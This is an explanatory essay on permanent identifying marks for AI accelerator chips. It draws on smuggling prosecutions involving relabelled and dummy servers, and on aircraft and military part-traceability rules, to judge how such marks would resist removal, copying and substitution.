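# Permanent machine-readable marks on AI chips and what aircraft part traceability teaches about tracking them

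## Part marks, AI accelerators and the need to tell one chip from another

Direct part marking means making an identifying code in the surface of a manufactured object, so that the code lasts as long as the surface. Aircraft makers mark parts this way when they may stay in service for more than thirty years, and the US Department of Defense requires a permanent machine-readable mark on equipment that costs more than $5,000. An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company NVIDIA, each of which costs far more than $5,000. The United States restricts where the most powerful accelerators may go, but smugglers evade the restrictions. One obvious idea is to mark accelerators the way aircraft makers mark parts.

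An aircraft bracket is one piece of metal, so a code cut into it marks the part itself. An AI accelerator is harder to mark because its valuable part is the silicon, and most of the surface that is convenient to engrave isn't silicon.

### Marks, stickers, plates and tags

Manufacturers make direct part marks by laser, by dot peening (pecking dots into metal with a hard stylus), by electrochemical etching, or by casting the code into the part. The usual code is a Data Matrix, a square grid of light and dark cells. Two solid edges in an L shape let a camera find the grid, and error correction lets it recover the message when scratches have destroyed some cells.

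A sticker can carry the same code on adhesive film. A data plate, which is tougher, is a small metal plate that the maker rivets or bonds to the equipment. A radio tag stores its number in a tiny chip with an antenna, so a scanner can pick up the number without seeing the tag. But stickers, plates and tags are all separate objects from the equipment, so anyone can take a genuine one off a scrapped machine and attach it to a different machine.

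Relabelling means removing, moving, altering or replacing the identifier on an item. Removing a direct part mark takes more work than removing a label and tends to leave traces, because someone has to grind, fill or overwrite the surface. The mark can be moved only with the surface it is on, which is a strong safeguard for a bracket but a weaker one for anything with a removable cover.

A part number identifies a design and is the same on every copy, while a serial number identifies a single copy. Tracking requires a unique item identifier, a character string that no other item in the world carries. Makers usually create one by joining a code for the issuing company to a serial number.

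### An accelerator from the inside out

Blackwell Ultra, a GPU that NVIDIA described in 2025, is a convenient example, although NVIDIA's driver documentation already has entries for its later Rubin architecture. It has two dies at its centre. A die is a single piece of silicon that carries circuits, and each of these is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A link that moves 10 terabytes a second joins the dies, so software can use them as one processor with 208 billion transistors.

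Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra package is an assembly that holds two compute dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a common base. Each stack is twelve layers high, and together they hold 288 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the packaging process as CoWoS-L, which comes from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A customs form would call the whole assembly one chip, though it contains two compute dies and ninety-six layers of memory, so an instruction to put a number on every chip doesn't make clear which parts to mark.

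The package sits on a module, the circuit board that plugs into a server. NVIDIA's HGX and DGX B300 systems hold eight GPUs each. The larger GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72, in 36 "superchips" that each connect two GPUs to one ordinary processor. Technicians can take these machines apart. NVIDIA's service drawings for the DGX B300 show a GPU tray separate from the motherboard tray, and Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU baseboard* gives instructions for installing the board that carries the previous generation of GPUs. A serial number on the server's case is therefore poor evidence of which GPUs are inside, even when everyone involved is honest.

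NVIDIA's hardware already carries many identifiers, the innermost of which is cryptographic. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused onto the GPU, which circuitry on the die uses to establish that the GPU is authentic. This key is a fused identity, meaning a number or secret key that the manufacturer writes permanently into a die and that a machine reads electronically. It makes attestation possible, in which the chip signs a reply to a challenge to prove that it holds a particular secret key, without revealing the key. For the switch system of its GB200 racks, NVIDIA specifies that only the attesting component knows its private key, and that a chain of certificates ties each key back to the company. The GPUs' own keys presumably work in much the same way.

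Software can also look up identifying numbers. The manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool for managing GPUs, defines a "GPU UUID" as a globally unique, immutable identifier that matches no physical label on the board. The manual also lists a 64-bit "per device identifier". A Blackwell Ultra GPU has one UUID for its two dies.

The board's serial number is the one that a person can read by eye. According to NVIDIA (2023), the number is on a sticker with a bar code, and every NVIDIA GPU has such a sticker somewhere, though the place varies by model. The same number is available through nvidia-smi, and on many servers through the management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff look after the machine remotely. NVIDIA calls the serial number globally unique and immutable too, but what it identifies is the board. The nvidia-smi manual warns that several GPUs on one board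 may share a serial number, and recommends the UUID to anyone who wants consistency. (In NVIDIA's sample records a baseboard and a GPU module both show the serial number 0321719078904. That is probably recycled sample text, but it illustrates the trouble nicely.)

Identifiers for the wider system mostly describe where a GPU is installed rather than the GPU itself. The tool can report the serial number of the chassis, the slot and tray that a GPU occupies, and a module ID. Lenovo's table for the B200 baseboard matches the socket SXM 1 to slot 21 and module ID 1, and SXM 2 to slot 24 and module ID 2. If a GPU is replaced, the new one in that socket has the same module ID as the old one.

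The visible identifier belongs to the board, and the GPU's own identifiers can't be seen from the outside. The only link between them is that NVIDIA's software displays both on the same screen.

### Four properties that are easy to run together

People who propose a permanent mark for chips tend to want it to have four properties, and a mark can have some without the others.

- It lasts: it stays readable through heat, handling, cleaning and attempts to remove it.
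- It is unique: whoever issues the identifiers has given this string to one item only.
- It is hard to copy: someone who has seen the mark cannot make a second one that passes inspection.
- It is bound to the die: there is a checkable link between the outer mark and the particular piece of silicon that it is meant to identify.

Uniqueness is easy to misunderstand because it describes only the issuer's records. An issuer can take care never to use a string twice, but that doesn't stop anyone else from putting the same string on another item.

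Suppose a manufacturer engraves a Data Matrix with a unique string into the metal lid of every accelerator package, deep enough that only grinding can remove it. A dishonest owner photographs the code on a working accelerator, has a machine shop engrave it into the lid of a dead one, and installs the dead one in the data centre in place of the working one, which goes abroad. An inspector who scans the lid gets a valid string at the correct address. Alternatively, the owner pries off the genuine lid and glues it over other silicon. This is called die substitution, and in this case even the mark is authentic. Both schemes are possible because the mark, although durable and unique when the factory issued it, can be copied and isn't tied to the die.

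The table rates four identifiers on these properties. The engraved lid is hypothetical, and the ratings are rough judgements about how each identifier works, because nobody has measured them side by side.

| Identifier | Lasts | Unique | Hard to copy | Bound to the die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-code sticker on the module | No | Yes, for the board | No | No |
| Data Matrix engraved in a lid | Yes | Yes | No | No |
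| UUID read through the driver | Yes | Yes | Only if the reader trusts the software | Only if the reader trusts the software |
| Fused key with attestation | Yes | Yes, if every GPU has its own key | Yes, short of a sophisticated physical attack | Yes |

Engraving is still useful alongside a fused key because attestation needs power, a host machine, working firmware and somebody willing to plug the module in. A customs officer with a crate of modules has none of these, and neither does an investigator looking at a photograph in a reseller's advertisement. Nertney and Mandakolathur also say NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks. A fused key is generally harder to fake than an outer mark but also harder to read, so the interesting designs use each to check the other.

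### Why governments want to identify single chips

The immediate motive is export control. In October 2022 and October 2023, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, using performance thresholds to decide which chips were covered. Enforcing these rules requires someone to check who holds a chip after the sale and notice when it moves on through a third country. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls provide no way to do either. NVIDIA has built a location service for its GPUs, which Wccftech's *NVIDIA Will Now Let Data Center Customers Track Their Entire AI GPU* presents as an answer to reports of smuggling. But the service is a tool for customers, and a customer who plans to sell its GPUs across a border has little reason to use it. Officials can also visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said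 they would be. These visits, called post-shipment verifications, work much better if the officials can recognise the goods.

A more speculative reason to identify individual chips is to verify an international agreement limiting AI development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Some of the methods they propose are deliberately low-tech. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, use unique identifiers to confirm that the right ones are present, and leave cameras behind. They think these inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access.

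Counting alone would be too weak for either purpose. If inspectors know only that a site should hold 10,000 accelerators, an operator can truck the same 10,000 from site to site ahead of them, or replace missing chips with older models from a warehouse. Identifiers prevent this kind of cheating if they are sound. They let someone with access to a chip check whether it is the one on the list, but they can't be used to locate it.

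### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of a physical identifier grew out of the idea of a register, a database that records each identifier, its holder and its declared location. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out an international version, drawing on 2023 work by Yonadav Shavit and by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, and auditors would check it for chips that had gone astray. To connect the ledger to the hardware, the paper suggests adding a physical unique identifier to each AI chip during production, though how to do this cheaply without harming the chip remains "an open question".

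The suggestion is attractive partly because so few factories can make such chips. Sastry and colleagues consider the analogy of "ghost guns", privately made firearms with no serial number, and conclude that nobody could easily build a plant to make untraced chips near the state of the art. If that is right, marking chips during manufacture would cover nearly every new accelerator, and the weak point would be what happens to the mark after the chip leaves the factory. Sastry and colleagues are less sure that a register is a good idea at all. They warn that it could threaten privacy and be abused by oppressive governments, and they disagree among themselves about which of their mechanisms would be desirable.

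In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) later listed hard-to-spoof chip IDs as an unsolved problem. They observed that export-controlled chips are easy to smuggle, and that nobody can tell where a chip is or who owns it once it has left the country. They name two candidate techniques. The first is to engrave identifiers during wafer fabrication, before the silicon disc is cut into individual dies. This is difficult because ordinary lithography repeats the same pattern, and numbering each die separately needs a tool that can write a different pattern every time. The second is a physical fingerprint, a measurable pattern of manufacturing variation that differs between items of the same model. Sastry and colleagues had mentioned this under its engineering name, the physically unclonable function. Reuel and colleagues leave open how secure both techniques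 would be and how much they would reduce usability and chip performance.

Neither technique produces a visible mark like those on aircraft parts. Engraving the identifier on the die at the wafer stage binds it directly to the silicon, but the finished package hides it from anyone without laboratory equipment. A fingerprint in the circuitry has no visible form.

How secure a plain mark needs to be depends on who is trying to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart consider nearly the hardest case, a well-resourced state trying to cheat on a treaty, and a serial number that any machine shop can copy would not stop such a state. But a mark that a state could easily defeat might still make fraud less profitable for a reseller with a heat gun and a label printer. Ansari separates commercial actors, non-state groups and states for a similar reason, and argues that governance hardware should aim to make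 tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals, but need not make it impossible. A direct part mark is more likely to meet that standard than to be impossible to forge.

A search of the preprint literature found proposals for chip identifiers but no trial in which anyone put aircraft-style direct part marks on AI accelerators and then tried to remove, copy or transplant them. Chip and server makers may have run such tests privately, if only to guard against warranty fraud.

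## What has been done to the labels and markings on chips

Smugglers have a lot of experience manipulating the labels that accelerators now carry, and American prosecutors have described their methods in court papers. Those papers are the best available guide to what a better identifier would have to withstand. Some smugglers tried to pass off a worthless object as a particular server, while others tried to disguise valuable GPUs as ordinary goods. A mark that stops one kind of fraud may do little to stop the other.

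### The dummy servers

Super Micro Computer is a Silicon Valley company that builds servers around NVIDIA's GPUs. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker they call a "fixer". The main official account is a U.S. Department of Justice press release summarising the indictment, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

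The alleged scheme relied on a buyer in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the court papers. Prosecutors say it bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. About $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The shipments were rushed because new US restrictions were due on 13 May. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a message from the indictment in which Liaw told an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

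As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

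For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor from inside Super Micro. The company planned a stricter audit for August 2025, and by then the real servers were in China. Prosecutors say the group replaced them with dummies, non-working replicas packed in Super Micro's boxes. Gerut reports that Sun expected the work to require about 100 people, along with forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse.

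Afterwards, Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. The number comes from the indictment, but it is Sun's own count, and nobody has published an independent one. Dividing $2.5 billion by 2,107 gives nearly $1.2 million per unit, well above the usual price of a server with eight GPUs, so the audit probably covered only part of what Company-1 had bought. The Justice Department writes of "thousands" of dummies over the whole scheme, while Gerut gives "hundreds" for the August audit. If both are right, many of the 2,107 units were not dummies, or nobody looked closely enough to tell. Prosecutors also allege that Super Micro's compliance worker spent the audit off site, at entertainment that Company-1 paid for.

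The Commerce Department visited next. In December 2025 its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sent an officer for a post-shipment verification. Before the visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the dummies from August. They used a hair dryer to remove and apply labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the dummies, then repacked everything. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun allegedly met the officer under the name "Michael" and claimed to work for Company-1's law firm. Fortune (2026) later wrote that the fake warehouse had fooled inspectors, but the Justice Department calls the December staging only "an attempt to pass an inspection".

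It isn't clear where the stickers came from. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the two men peeled them off real shipping documents, while Fortune reports that they took shipping labels off packages. The official release mentions only removing and attaching stickers. If the stickers came from the diverted servers, the group transferred genuine labels with genuine serial numbers to the dummies. If the group printed the stickers, it copied the labels. A third possibility is that Sun and the broker were moving stickers among the dummies, because the Commerce Department wanted to see different serial numbers from the ones Super Micro's auditors had asked for.

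Anyone designing a replacement for the sticker would want to know whether the group moved existing labels or made its own. A code engraved in metal can't be peeled off, so it would have prevented a transfer, but it would have been much less effective against a group that was already making new labels.

An inspector could also have plugged in a dummy and found out at once that it didn't work, which is a simpler test than checking any mark. This is awkward in a warehouse full of sealed boxes, but testing a few units picked at random might have been enough.

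### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty in federal court in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). Patel lists the four counts as conspiracy to violate export controls, conspiracy to smuggle goods, conspiracy to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. The March charges included only the three conspiracies. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027.

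Sun has therefore admitted to conspiring to divert the servers. But pleading guilty to a count doesn't necessarily mean accepting every detail prosecutors attached to it, and none of these reporters describes Sun telling the court about the stickers. The claim about the hair dryer is still an allegation, though an unusually well-supported one, because the Justice Department has published stills from the cameras.

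Liaw denies the charges and is free on a $5 million bond. According to Patel, the court moved the trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and an investigation led by its board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, as Gerut (2026) reported in August. The prosecutors' claims about Liaw's and Chang's roles have not been tested at trial.

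### A brand called SANDKYAN

The smugglers in a Houston case needed to disguise real GPUs as something that nobody would stop at a border.

The details come from a sworn affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025). Fox, a special agent of the Bureau of Industry and Security, wrote it to support a charge against Benlin Yuan, president of a Virginia IT company with a parent in Beijing. Such a complaint has to show only probable cause, so Yuan's role is an allegation. The evidence for the relabelling is stronger, because an undercover agent watched it happen.

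On 12 May 2025 that agent spent about an hour in a New Jersey warehouse, where two engineers were opening boxes of NVIDIA baseboards (boards that each carry several GPUs). The engineers were covering NVIDIA's product codes with preprinted labels that had new bar codes and the brand name SANDKYAN. They also removed some NVIDIA labels. One of them told the agent that they had to cover all the original labels for "export purposes". Investigators searched for a company called SANDKYAN and found nothing.

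By the next day someone had relabelled the boxes to match the boards. They had taped over the anti-tampering tape and added labels that described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan, with new product, carton and serial numbers and QR codes. In export filings from March to May 2025, a New York shipping company also declared a series of "adapter" shipments to an air freight facility near Toronto's airport, each marked as needing no licence. One bill of lading covers 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" bound for Hong Kong.

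The invented serial numbers didn't have to match any record, because nobody was going to look up a SANDKYAN adapter in a register. The labels only had to look like those on ordinary electronics, which is much easier than forging the identity of a particular server. They seem to have worked for about two months. The agents found the warehouse through a tip, not by inspecting a shipment.

After agents took the goods away, the owners decided that the undercover agent had stolen them. They offered $1 million to get the goods back, but wanted to check them before paying. Six people arrived on 27 May with packets of instructions in English and Mandarin, which included photographs of NVIDIA's labels and of baseboards disguised as SANDKYAN products. They opened every box and made an inventory. Smugglers also need to know which GPU is which, and these smugglers needed photographs to tell because they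 had hidden the manufacturer's labels. The $1 million arrived the same day, and agents formally detained the goods the next morning.

The detained goods were worth about $30.3 million. Fox's list includes 91 baseboards with H200 GPUs, 20 with older A100s, 31 servers, and 23 baseboards whose part and model were unknown "due to label modifications". Those 23 were still listed as unidentified when Fox signed the affidavit, six months after the detention. This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that relabelling can keep information from investigators even when they have the hardware. Export rules apply to particular models, so an investigator who can't name the model will struggle to show that it needed a licence.

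The smugglers' own inventory probably identifies the 23 unidentified baseboards on the government's list. The inventory has 91 H200 baseboards, 43 A100 modules, 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards. The government also counted 91 H200 baseboards. Its 20 A100 baseboards and 23 unidentified ones add up to 43, and its 31 servers equal the smugglers' 2 servers plus 29 motherboards. If the totals match because both lists describe the same goods, the 23 boards were A100s, though it would have been better to read that from the boards themselves.

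In late May 2025, Yuan's company had a smaller batch of 85 A100 GPUs in its Virginia office. A contact in Shenzhen asked an employee, who was cooperating with investigators, to remove every label bearing NVIDIA's name from the inner packages and put new shipping marks on the outer boxes. According to the affidavit, Yuan accepted the removal but didn't want the false labels, because they might look suspicious. The employee removed the old labels, gave them to agents, and put nothing in their place. A parcel containing hundreds of SANDKYAN labels still arrived from Hong Kong.

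When agents reached the shipment at a warehouse in New Jersey, it had new labels that said "Contactor controllers". Within days, the destination changed from Germany to Taiwan, and the packing list now described the goods as "PCIE Modules". On 10 June agents, who were already following the pallet, opened all 26 boxes and found the 85 GPUs, worth about $663,000, despite the false labels.

In the wider Houston investigation, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs.

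### When nobody touches the goods

Smugglers can also leave the hardware unaltered and lie about where it is going. The U.S. Department of Justice charged a group of US citizens and Chinese nationals who had no licences and allegedly lied about the destination of their exports. Two of the exports allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two more, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

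This method is much older than the AI boom. Super Micro itself pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. According to Gerut's account of the court records, six shipments went through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003. The Commerce Department accused the company of declaring that it needed no licence. A permanent mark on those servers would still have been genuine after they reached Iran.

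If an investigator finds a diverted accelerator, its identifier could still lead back to the first buyer, provided that somebody recorded the sale. Marks could also make diverted hardware less useful. In *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026), an NVIDIA spokesperson said that the company gives no service or support for illegally diverted systems. To apply that policy to a board sent in for repair, NVIDIA has to identify the board.

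### Chips with new names

Counterfeiters were changing the markings on ordinary electronic components long before anyone smuggled an AI accelerator. They take chips from scrapped circuit boards, remove the printing from the top, resurface it, and print a different part number, quality grade or date. The result is a real chip with a false label, and it may work for a while.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee investigated the trade because the parts were getting into weapons and aircraft. In its May 2012 report, the committee counted about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts in the military supply chain in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. Those totals cover every kind of suspected counterfeit, not only re-marked chips. The committee's staff traced over a hundred of the cases back through chains of resellers, and more than 70 per cent led to China.

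In a purchasing test from the same period, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, bought 16 military-grade parts through online trading platforms, and none was genuine. The office had made up some of the part numbers it requested. Sellers supplied parts for those too, so they were evidently willing to mark the chips they had with any number a customer asked for.

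Grinding off a permanent mark leaves traces, but counterfeiters who re-mark chips can hide them from a casual inspector by resurfacing the whole top of the chip. Re-marking was profitable even though most of the parts in this trade were cheap. An A100 from the Virginia batch was worth about $7,800, enough to pay for a lot of careful resurfacing.

### What a permanent mark would have changed

The table sorts the acts in these cases and gives a judgement about each. Each judgement applies to a plain direct part mark with a unique item identifier, applied at the factory to the module or package, with nothing linking it to the die.

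| Act | Documented example | Effect of a permanent mark |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | NVIDIA labels taken off the packaging of 85 A100s | Exposed it, once someone opened the boxes: the GPUs would still have carried their identifiers |
| Transfer | Serial-number stickers on dummy servers, if they came from real ones | Stopped it, because the mark doesn't peel off |
| Copying | The same stickers, if the group printed them; false part numbers on old components | Made no difference, unless someone noticed the same identifier in two places |
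| Alteration | SANDKYAN labels over NVIDIA's product codes | Exposed it, once someone lifted the label |
| Replacement of the whole item | Dummy servers in place of real ones | Exposed it, if the inspector opened the case and the dummy had no copied marks inside |
| Forged papers, goods untouched | False destinations for 400 A100s | Made no difference at the border, but could have helped to trace the GPUs later |

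A permanent mark would have stopped only label transfer outright, and the people moving the labels could have engraved copied codes on imitation modules instead. If each of Sun's 2,107 units was supposed to hold eight GPUs, the group would have needed 16,856 imitation modules, each engraved with the right code, to pass an inspection that looked inside. That is much more work than moving stickers, but prosecutors describe a group that could already obtain thousands of replica servers and plan for a staff of 100, with $2.5 billion in sales to protect. The extra work might have made the fraud slower and easier to notice, but it is hard to believe that the cost alone would have deterred the group.

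Permanent marks look more useful against the SANDKYAN method, in which engineers in New Jersey were putting stickers on pallets of baseboards. A sticker covers an engraved code as quickly as a printed one, but the engraved code is still there when an investigator peels the sticker off. With engraved identifiers, agents could have looked up the 23 unidentified baseboards on the day they detained them. To prevent that, a smuggler would have to grind every board or package, which could damage the hardware.

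Permanent marks help only if someone opens the box and checks them. The "adapter" shipments got through because their paperwork looked routine, not because the boards had never had a readable code. Most had started out with good NVIDIA labels. A customs officer who has no reason to doubt that a board is an adapter won't lift its label to look for an engraving.

The position of the mark on the hardware also matters. The stickers in the Super Micro case were on boxes and server cases, which are the easiest parts to imitate. If the mark had been on the module, an inspector would have had to open the case to check it, and the group would have had to put something convincing inside. A mark on the package is closer to the silicon, but a heat sink usually covers the package in a data-centre GPU, so few inspectors would see it. Neither position protects against die substitution.

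A mark also can't do much about an inspector who colludes with the people being inspected. If prosecutors are right, one of Super Micro's audits had a friendly auditor, and during the next a compliance worker was out being entertained. A machine-readable code helps a little, because the inspector can photograph it on each unit and someone in another office can compare the photos with the manufacturer's sales records. A dishonest inspector could photograph a printed sheet of codes instead, so the person checking the photos would also want to see the hardware around each code.

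## How an aircraft part is identified for life, and how the system has been cheated

A permanent mark gives an aircraft part a number, which a mechanic can use to find the records of who made the part, who inspected it and how much it has flown. The mark alone doesn't make the part fit to fly, and aviation rules forbid the mechanic to install it if those records aren't in order. Airlines trust this system enough to buy engine parts through brokers they know little about. A broker in Surrey, England, abused that trust for four and a half years, mostly by editing PDF files.

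### Marking parts after Challenger

NASA took up direct part marking after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. According to SpaceNews, the agency's Marshall Space Flight Center ran a study in 1987, led by industrial engineer Fred Schramm, to find out whether two-dimensional codes marked on parts would be a good way to track the millions of parts in the shuttle programme.

The aim was to prevent mistakes. *VID...Now That's Gonna Leave A Mark*, a NASA presentation from about twenty years after the accident, credits the codes with reducing two threats to flight safety, data entry errors and parts that stay unmarked all their lives. *Parts Quality Management* (Moss, Chakrabarti and Scott, 2013) explains that some parts have no room for readable text, so their makers rely on marked packaging. Once such a part is unpacked, nobody can connect it to a database entry, and it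 may have to be scrapped even if nothing is wrong with it. An etched Data Matrix can be as small as 300 micrometres, so it fits on parts that have no room for text.

Moss and colleagues also call the Data Matrix highly secure and hard to counterfeit, but this is difficult to accept because a machine shop can copy one from a photograph. They have much better evidence that the marks last. One kind of laser mark earned the top reading grade before and after four years outside the International Space Station.

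The document history in NASA's *Applying Data Matrix Identification Symbols on Aerospace Parts* (2008) dates the first release of the agency's marking standard to June 2001. NASA made the standard inactive for new designs in February 2016, but says it had already become a basis for most other part-marking standards around the world. Those standards therefore build on the work of an agency whose technicians had no motive to disguise a shuttle part, so its marks had to survive paint, heat and vacuum but not deliberate removal by an owner.

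### One engine disc, from the factory to scrap

A turbine disc is a heavy metal wheel that holds a ring of blades inside a jet engine. Repeated spinning, heating and cooling slowly fatigue the metal, and a disc that bursts can throw fragments through the engine's casing. The manufacturer therefore limits the disc's life to a set number of cycles, each roughly one flight. Suppose the limit for a new disc is 20,000 cycles.

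The manufacturer starts by giving the disc a permanent, legible serial number that no other part shares. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires this for any part with a mandatory replacement time or inspection interval. The rule is section 45.15 of its regulations, *Marking requirements for PMA articles, TSO articles, and Critical parts*, as it stood in June 2026 in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The rule doesn't mention a Data Matrix, so a manufacturer could comply with ordinary numerals. If the FAA finds that a part is too small to mark, the manufacturer attaches the information to the part or its container.

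Marking a disc requires precision. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Marking Aircraft Components*, by an executive at a marking-machine maker, large engine parts may need 15 or more marks, each within a tenth of a millimetre of its planned position. Some engine parts cost more than $100,000, and a badly placed mark can make one worthless. Before a robot starts work, the operator scans an identifier linked to the factory's records so the robot puts the right number on the right disc.

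The disc also needs a release certificate before anyone can install it. Picken (2026) describes the process in *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks*. An approved inspector checks the new part, completes the certificate and sends it with the part. The certificate names the manufacturer and the regulator, describes the part, gives any serial number that the regulations require, and states that the part conforms to its approved design. The serial number is the only link between the certificate and that individual disc. The inspector signs and dates the certificate, which has its own tracking number, and the issuer must keep a copy for later checks.

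Suppose a workshop removes the disc from its engine after 6,000 cycles. Under section 43.10, as given in eCFR's *Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts* in July 2026, whoever removes the disc must control it in a way that deters anyone from installing it after it reaches its limit. They can keep a record of the part number, serial number and cycles flown, updated at each removal. They can also attach a tag with the same information or mark the disc with the cycles flown. The workshop can skip this step if it removes the disc only for maintenance and puts it back in the same engine, with no flying in between.

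A workshop that wants to mark the count on a life-limited part can ask the company that holds the design for instructions. Section 45.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Marking of life-limited parts*, requires the company to provide them or state that marking would compromise the part. Accelerators would need a similar rule, because an outsider can't tell where it is safe to engrave a package.

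Suppose a second airline buys the disc and flies it for another 9,000 cycles, making 15,000 in all. The seller had to hand over the record, tag or mark along with the disc. If a third airline now considers buying it, Section 43.10 requires only the current total, but a careful buyer wants evidence for every cycle since manufacture, which the trade calls back-to-birth records. If two years of records are missing, the disc might have 5,000 cycles left or none. A mechanic can look for cracks but can't count past flights from the metal, so the buyer has to assume none are left. Two discs that look identical can therefore differ in value by nearly the full price of a disc because one has better records.

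Section 45.13 also forbids anyone to remove or change the required identification of an aircraft, engine or propeller without the FAA's approval, or to put one aircraft's identification plate on another. It covers propeller blades and hubs too, but it doesn't name engine discs. A disc's number is still protected in practice, because a thief who grinds it off separates the disc from its records, and no honest airline will install the disc without them. A thief would profit more by giving a worn disc the number and records of a younger one, much as a dishonest owner might copy the code from a working accelerator on to a dead one.

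At 20,000 cycles the disc can't fly again, though it may still look sound and its serial number is still genuine. The owner may keep it if they record its status and store it apart from usable parts. An owner who chooses to destroy it must leave it "beyond repair and incapable of being reworked to appear to be airworthy". The rule covers appearance because a dishonest dealer could sell a worn-out disc that still looks usable. Broken accelerators would cause a similar problem, because someone could show inspectors a broken module with a genuine mark in place of a working one. Crushing broken modules and cancelling their numbers in the register would be a cheap precaution.

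Congress ordered the FAA to write these disposal rules. It also barred the agency from requiring anyone to mark parts that had come off aircraft before the rules took effect, according to the Federal Register's *Safe Disposition of Life Limited Aircraft Parts* (2002). A scheme for accelerators would also begin with many unmarked ones already in use and would need a policy for them.

### The Defense Department and its old equipment

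In 2003 the US Department of Defense (DoD) told its buyers to write marking requirements into contracts for new equipment, and in 2004 it extended the programme to items already in its inventory. A military standard, MIL-STD-130, sets out how to apply the marks. All of them carry a Data Matrix, but *Defense Logistics* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes most as labels or data plates, with direct part marking for certain cases. Much of this "permanent" identification could therefore be moved to another item.

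Price was originally the main test of which items needed a mark. Suppliers had to mark anything that cost the government $5,000 or more, along with cheaper items that the military tracked individually or considered essential to a mission. The current instruction, DoD (2024), relies more on judgement. The office that manages a type of item decides whether the department needs to trace each unit. It must require tracing for several categories, including capital equipment and safety-critical items, and may require it for items that attract counterfeiters.

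The contract rules now contain both tests. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 11* (2026) took effect in February 2026. Its policy section refers to the managing office's decision, but the standard clause for suppliers still has the $5,000 threshold.

To comply, a supplier marks the item with a unique item identifier, checks that a scanner can read the code, and reports the identifier to the department's registry on delivery. *Item Unique Identification and Valuation* (2023), the clause in the department's purchasing rules (DFARS), forbids the supplier from using the same identifier on two items. If a contract requires marks on components inside the item, the supplier also reports which larger item contains each one. A register of accelerators could copy this directly, giving an inspector who opened a server a list of the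 eight modules that should be inside.

The registry records an item's identifier when the government accepts the item, and other systems track it after that. GAO's auditors watched staff at an armoury scan each weapon in and out while software matched it to the person who held it. But in 2012 some of these systems worked in isolation. One Air Force system held data for a single base and couldn't share it with any other.

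In October 2011 the registry also contained 1.6 million "virtual" identifiers for items that nobody had yet marked, often because a component was inside something else and wasn't worth removing. The 2024 instruction no longer allows them, which is sensible if a registry is meant to let someone compare an entry with an object.

Progress with old equipment was poor. GAO collected these figures in October 2011, almost seven years after the department began to require the marks.

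| Part of the department | Existing items that needed marks | Items marked |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 15.0 million | 1.2 million |
| Navy | 60.6 million | Not reported |
| Marine Corps | 3.1 million | 0.3 million |
| Air Force | 13.3 million | 1.2 million |
| Defense Logistics Agency | 30.0 million | None |
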